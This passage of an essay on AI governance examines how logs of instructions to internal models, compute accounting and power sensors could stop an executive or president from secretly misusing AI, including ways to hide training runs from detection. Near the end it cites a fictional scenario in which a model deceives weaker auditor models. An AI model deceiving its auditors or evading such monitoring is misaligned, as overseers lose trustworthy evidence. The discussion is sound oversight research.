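The leader can use a model that the log doesn't cover. Apollo Research notes that some AI companies give only select teams or executives access to powerful internal models. There may be good security reasons for this, but only the few employees who know the model exists could notice that its instructions are missing from the log. A leader can also ask for an exemption, for example to protect legal advice. Gaps can also arise without anyone meaning harm, as the contractors' eleven months without a flag showed.

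The usual remedy is to require several people to agree before anyone switches off logging or exempts a model. If each of three approvers has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to an improper request, and they decide independently, all three will give in 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). But if the chief executive chose them for their loyalty and each has a 90 per cent chance of giving in, all three will give in 73 per cent of the time. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive can't appoint or dismiss. Every exemption should also expire after a day or so unless the approvers renew it, because a false emergency gets harder to keep up over time.

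An approver may know that a request is improper and still be afraid to refuse. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that companies report whether they log all interactions with internal models, and whether staff have a confidential way to report being pressured. They also want security tests to include insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service. A test of the log could treat the chief executive as such an insider.

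A developer could also train its models to do consequential work only if the log has issued a receipt for the instruction. An unlogged copy would then be of little use, even on a machine the plotter controls. This is a good defence against an executive who can use the models but not alter them. However, whoever controls training can produce a version without this requirement, and a guardrail-free model may never have had it. Models that report abuse have the same weakness, since the person who directs their training can also decide what counts as abuse and who receives the report. AI Futures Project suggests requiring all sufficiently powerful models to follow their published rules inside the company too, so that nobody has a private model that obeys every order. Someone outside the company would have to check that the models follow those rules.

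### Comparing computing capacity with logged use

An unlogged model still has to run on chips, so an auditor can compare the total computing work accounted for in the log with what the company's chips could have done. Researchers developed this method, called compute accounting, mainly for treaties between states that don't trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes it as checking that declared uses account for enough of the total computing work to rule out large secret uses.

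Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity in a month and the log explains 92. The auditor has eight to account for:

| What the chips did | Evidence | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Logged work | The instruction log | 92 |
| Nothing | Electricity meters | 4 |
| Failed jobs and repairs | Engineers' records | 2 |
| Unknown | None | 2 |

If the company has 100,000 chips, one unit is 1,000 chips running all month. Nobody can explain what 2,000 chips did for a month, and that gap is large enough to justify demanding an answer.

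The sum is useful only if the leader can't alter the total. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider keeps its own copy of the bill. If the company owns them, outsiders could install sealed meters on the power supply.

The 92 is harder to establish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a company might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. In the example, the company could honestly declare 40 units for a training run that used 60. If the auditor allows for this, a dishonest company that repeats no calculations can hide 20 units of other work. If she doesn't, she will accuse honest companies that do repeat them. Baker and colleagues add that a chip's useful work can range from below 1 per cent of its theoretical maximum to around 90 per cent,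 and that nobody has a simple way to deduce it from outside measurements.

Sensors could help check what the chips were doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the experiment used only one chip running a small model, and Kimpson didn't test the detector against an opponent who adapts to it.

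At the scale of a whole data centre, the evidence comes from simulations. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Of eight ways to hide, one worked against short observations, but they still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs when they observed for a full day. In small-scale tests, hiding in this way took between 93 and 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result, which would leave a larger gap in the auditor's sum.

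Compute accounting can therefore reveal a large secret training run, but not a secret conversation. If an executive's four requests used 64 chips for five hours, they would account for 320 of the month's 72 million chip-hours, or about 0.0004 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

The executive could also do everything in the open. Davidson told AXRP that anyone worried about coups should focus less on finding rogue uses of computing power and more on examining the "legitimate" ones. If the executive records his disloyal training as part of the work on the next model, all 100 units will be accounted for in the log. The accounts therefore have to show who ordered each large job and why, and someone has to question the reasons given.

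### Entries that are false from the start

Anyone can lie about the purpose of an instruction, but a leader can also change the facts that would expose the lie. If he rewrites his own job description to include preparing training data, a reviewer who compares his requests with his duties will find that they match. If he appoints the person who approves his requests, the approval will be authentic but will provide little evidence that the requests are legitimate. The record of duties and approvals should therefore come from people outside his control, such as the board's secretary.

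Other employees may know that an entry is false. Anyone on the audit team could have contradicted the executive's story about an exercise. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that whistleblowers may know something that conflicts with an official declaration without realising that anybody has broken a rule. An investigator can find the conflict by asking them about ordinary facts.

To make it safe for employees to report to investigators, Baker and colleagues propose an office that the investigators physically secure. The inspected organisation would have to send a range of employees there regularly, so that it couldn't tell which of them had reported anything. Baker and colleagues also mention financial rewards. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million, with awards set at 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips helped bring in.

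Whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people know. If 200 employees see signs of a plot and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If AI agents do most of the work and only three employees know, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence each other, but Forethought fears that automation will cause this kind of fall. A company could partly offset it by requiring that a few people who have no special reason to be loyal to the leader follow each important project.

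### A copy he can't reach

An outside witness that holds the log's fingerprints can show that somebody rewrote the log. A leader who knows this may stop sending them, so the witness should treat a missing fingerprint as an alarm. A log that sends one every hour sends 8,760 a year. If ordinary faults delay one in a thousand, the witness has about nine alarms a year to investigate, which is manageable.

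The leader will have an explanation for each gap, so the rules should not require anyone to prove what he did during the gap. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear agreements, a state's refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal an offence. The fines on banks worked the same way. A company's contract with its witness could require any unexplained gap of more than a day to be reported to the board, the auditor and the regulator at the same time.

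Fingerprints can't restore entries that the person being recorded deletes, so somebody else also has to hold copies. The company could give encrypted copies to institutions that have reasons to distrust it and each other, such as a competitor, a university and an audit firm, and split the key among other people. That person would then have to win over several institutions to destroy the record. Forethought similarly proposes fingerprinting a model's weights immediately after training, saving the fingerprint in several safe places, and checking regularly that nobody has altered the weights.

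These copies protect only what has already been recorded. The leader can still cancel the contracts. That would set off the alarm, but the outsiders would receive nothing new. A patient leader would do better to leave the log running normally and give his important instructions elsewhere, because the checkpoints would still arrive on time and the alarm would not go off.

### A reader who can act

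On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and it was the kind of body that should receive an alert about him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Lawfare argues that independent safety committees have proved ineffective when they exist only at board level. It calls for oversight inside the company as well, and for a body that can override the chief executive, but acknowledges that the OpenAI case shows even this may not be enough. There, the board's legal power had little effect once the staff sided with the chief executive it had dismissed.

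The episode also supports keeping logs. The board explained its decision in a short, vague statement about Altman's lack of candour, and employees had to decide whom to believe. An authenticated record of a serious abuse might have persuaded some of them to side with the board. But a log would not have helped if there was no such abuse, and employees with valuable shares might have overlooked it to protect their money.

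A company can rely less on its directors' courage by deciding in advance what happens when the log has an unexplained gap. For example, the servers could lock all guardrail-free models until the board and an outside auditor both agree to unlock them. The leader would then have to persuade people to act, rather than just needing them to do nothing. However, a software fault could stop legitimate research for a day, and the engineers who maintain the lock would still work for the leader.

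### When a head of government controls the record

The developer of an AI system may have no record of a president's instructions to it. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, government contracts often require zero data retention, and much of the most dangerous use, in the military, intelligence and surveillance, is secret. The agency would then have the only record, and an official could classify it. Legislators often lack both the access and the expertise to examine it.

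A president can also claim to own the record. After Nixon, Congress made presidents' official papers public property under the Presidential Records Act. According to the American Historical Association's *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act*, a Justice Department memorandum has declared the act unconstitutional, which could block public access to hundreds of millions of records. The administration holds that papers created in the White House belong to Donald Trump, as Johnson reports in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026).

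So far, outsiders have been able to resist. The historians and the watchdog group American Oversight sued, and a court blocked the administration from disregarding the act. American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) describes the briefs that three groups filed in August in support of the block. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the appeals judges pressed hard against the claim of private ownership at a hearing in October. But the case could still go to the Supreme Court, and if the administration wins there, a president's prompts to an AI system might be his to keep or destroy.

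The president can also dismiss many of the people who might read them. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC would enforce AI companies' disclosures under the Senate measure described earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve.

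Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of members, or the consent of a member from the minority party, before such a commission can act. Either requirement could stop a president's appointees from searching a company's instruction log for material against his opponents, but it could not make them investigate the president. He could also keep the commission from acting by leaving seats empty.

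The people who read the logs therefore have to be outside the executive branch. Forethought proposes that the US government log all its use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. National security whistleblowers would have a right to talk to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would have more staff to examine secret uses of AI. Forethought would also like allied countries to help oversee any single national AI project.

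These proposals reduce the risk of dismissal, because a president can't sack a judge, a senator or an ally. They do less to stop the people being recorded from controlling the record where it is made. The agency would run the software that sends the flags, and the FBI's unrecorded filter has shown that a court can miss a whole category of activity. Federal records law covers agencies, but the president's own papers come under the act he is contesting. An ally that depends on American protection may also keep quiet about what it reads.

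An AI system that refuses illegal orders would matter more in a government than in a company, because a government can do so much harm before a court can intervene. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. But governments can write requirements for the models they buy, so this remedy also depends on who controls training.

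### Would removing the safeguards cost too much?

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that removing established ones is difficult. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. Cutting off information harms other powerful people, who may resist, and a coalition of them might be strong enough to win. It is also harder to justify removing a safeguard that hardly slows anyone down. Finally, nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to agree now on rules that would stop anyone from doing so.

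The point about cost holds for logs, because tamper-evident records are so cheap that a leader could not plausibly call them a burden. He would need another excuse. In the AI Futures story, an inquiry into spies gives him a good one, since it explains both the missing records and the secrecy. The argument about not knowing who will have the chance is weaker, because a chief executive whose company is already ahead can make a reasonable guess.

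Most of the reply depends on other people seeing the removal. How much that is worth depends on who they are, when they find out and what they can do:

| Who would notice that logging had stopped | How soon | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who run the log | At once | Refuse or report it, at the risk of their jobs |
| An outside witness | Within an hour or two | Raise the alarm, but not enter the building |
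| The board | When somebody tells it, or at its next meeting | Dismiss the leader, if the staff and investors accept it |
| California's emergency office | Up to three months later, if the summary mentions it | Pass the matter to the attorney general |
| The public | When somebody publishes it | Complain, vote or stop buying |

The people who would notice first have the least power. An alarm helps only if

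notice + decision + action < time until the harm

with each term measured in days. Suppose a witness raises the alarm within an hour, the board needs two weeks to investigate and meet, and it takes a day to lock the models. That is about 15 days, which is soon enough to stop a training run that takes two months but far too late for a change to a standing instruction. Courts take longer still. The dispute over presidential papers was before the appeals court in August and still there in October.

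A company can also remove a safeguard publicly without consequence. When Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped its routine check of training data against its constitution, the public could not reverse the decision. Employees may be better placed, because Anthropic gives its unredacted safety roadmap to all full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps choose the board. A leader who wanted to drop a goal would have to explain it to all of them, but a safeguard can also fail while its goal remains in the roadmap.

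The point about contracts may not hold against a head of government. Davidson himself told AXRP that nothing explicit stops the executive branch from demanding models without guardrails, and that AI companies might be in a weak position to refuse. Even if a government can't rewrite a contract itself, it may be able to pressure the company into rewriting it. Publicity does sometimes help. Forethought says a conflict between Anthropic and the Department of War drew Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. But the rules on such weapons are in a departmental directive that the government could withdraw at any time. If they were in a statute, the government would at least have to win a vote to change them or openly break the law.

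Forethought's reply is therefore strongest against an opportunist who would have to dismantle several safeguards in front of people able to stop him. It is weakest in an emergency, when a leader can suspend all the safeguards at once with public support, and against someone who patiently weakens them one at a time. A company or government can prepare for an emergency by deciding beforehand which records it must keep throughout.

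### Can a log be worse than none?

A board that receives a clean audit every quarter may stop asking questions, drop other safeguards and reassure the regulator. If the leader controls the log, the board is then worse off than if it knew it had no log.

Suppose the directors think there is a 5 per cent chance that their chief executive is abusing the company's models. An audit that would catch 80 per cent of such abuse, and never accuses an innocent person, comes back clean. The chance falls to about 1 per cent:

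(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

But if he can keep the log clean whatever he does, the audit gives them no evidence and the chance is still 5 per cent. If they think it equally likely that he can and that he can't, the chance is about 3 per cent. Directors who act as if the chance were 1 per cent are assuming that he can't, which the audit didn't test.

Kimpson, who distinguishes loud failures from silent ones, found the same danger in his power sensor. When he left a permitted activity out of the reference recordings, the detector raised the alarm almost continuously during that activity, which made the mistake obvious. But when an operator slipped training into the recordings, the detector could miss hidden training while raising no alarm about declared work. Testing the detector with known training exposed one kind of silent failure but not another.

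A tester can plant fake improper instructions in a log to see whether reviewers catch them. If they do, this shows only that they catch abuse that resembles the fakes and takes the same route. The tester should therefore choose the instructions and the route without telling the leader's staff, and auditors should state in every report which routes they did not test.

In the AI Futures story, rival chief executives insist on having their own models audit the winner's. The results are clean because the model under examination can deceive its weaker examiners. The rivals rightly remain suspicious, but officials put this down to envy, and the bad audit makes their warning easier to ignore. This is a reason to publish an audit's limits as prominently as its result, and to keep every other check on a leader even when the log is clean. The log is still needed, because without a record a board has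 only the leader's word for what he did.

### A weapon against rivals

One faction can also use a log to purge another. Suppose an employee gives AI systems 200 instructions on each of 250 working days, or 50,000 a year. If 0.1 per cent of them break some rule, she has broken a rule 50 times, and so has nearly everyone else. A leader who can search the log by name can therefore almost always find real evidence to justify dismissing someone he dislikes.

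Before AI, doing this to everyone took too much work. Similarly, Forethought points out that governments often don't fully use their legal powers because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law in full against his opponents and leave his friends alone.

Baker and colleagues warn that systems for checking compliance can concentrate information and power, and suggest that several parties approve any enforcement. For an instruction log, those parties should include people from the faction under suspicion or people it trusts. Searches should start from an event, such as a missing approval, and cover everyone involved. A request to read everything one named person has typed should require evidence from outside the log.

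A complete log can help expose a purge as well as help carry one out. Suppose 40 employees have broken the same rule, and five of them had opposed the chief executive. He dismisses three of those five and no one else. If he had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three would be opponents is about one in a thousand (10/9,880). An auditor who receives only the three files will find each dismissal justified, but one who can see all 40 cases has strong grounds to ask why the other 37 people kept their jobs.
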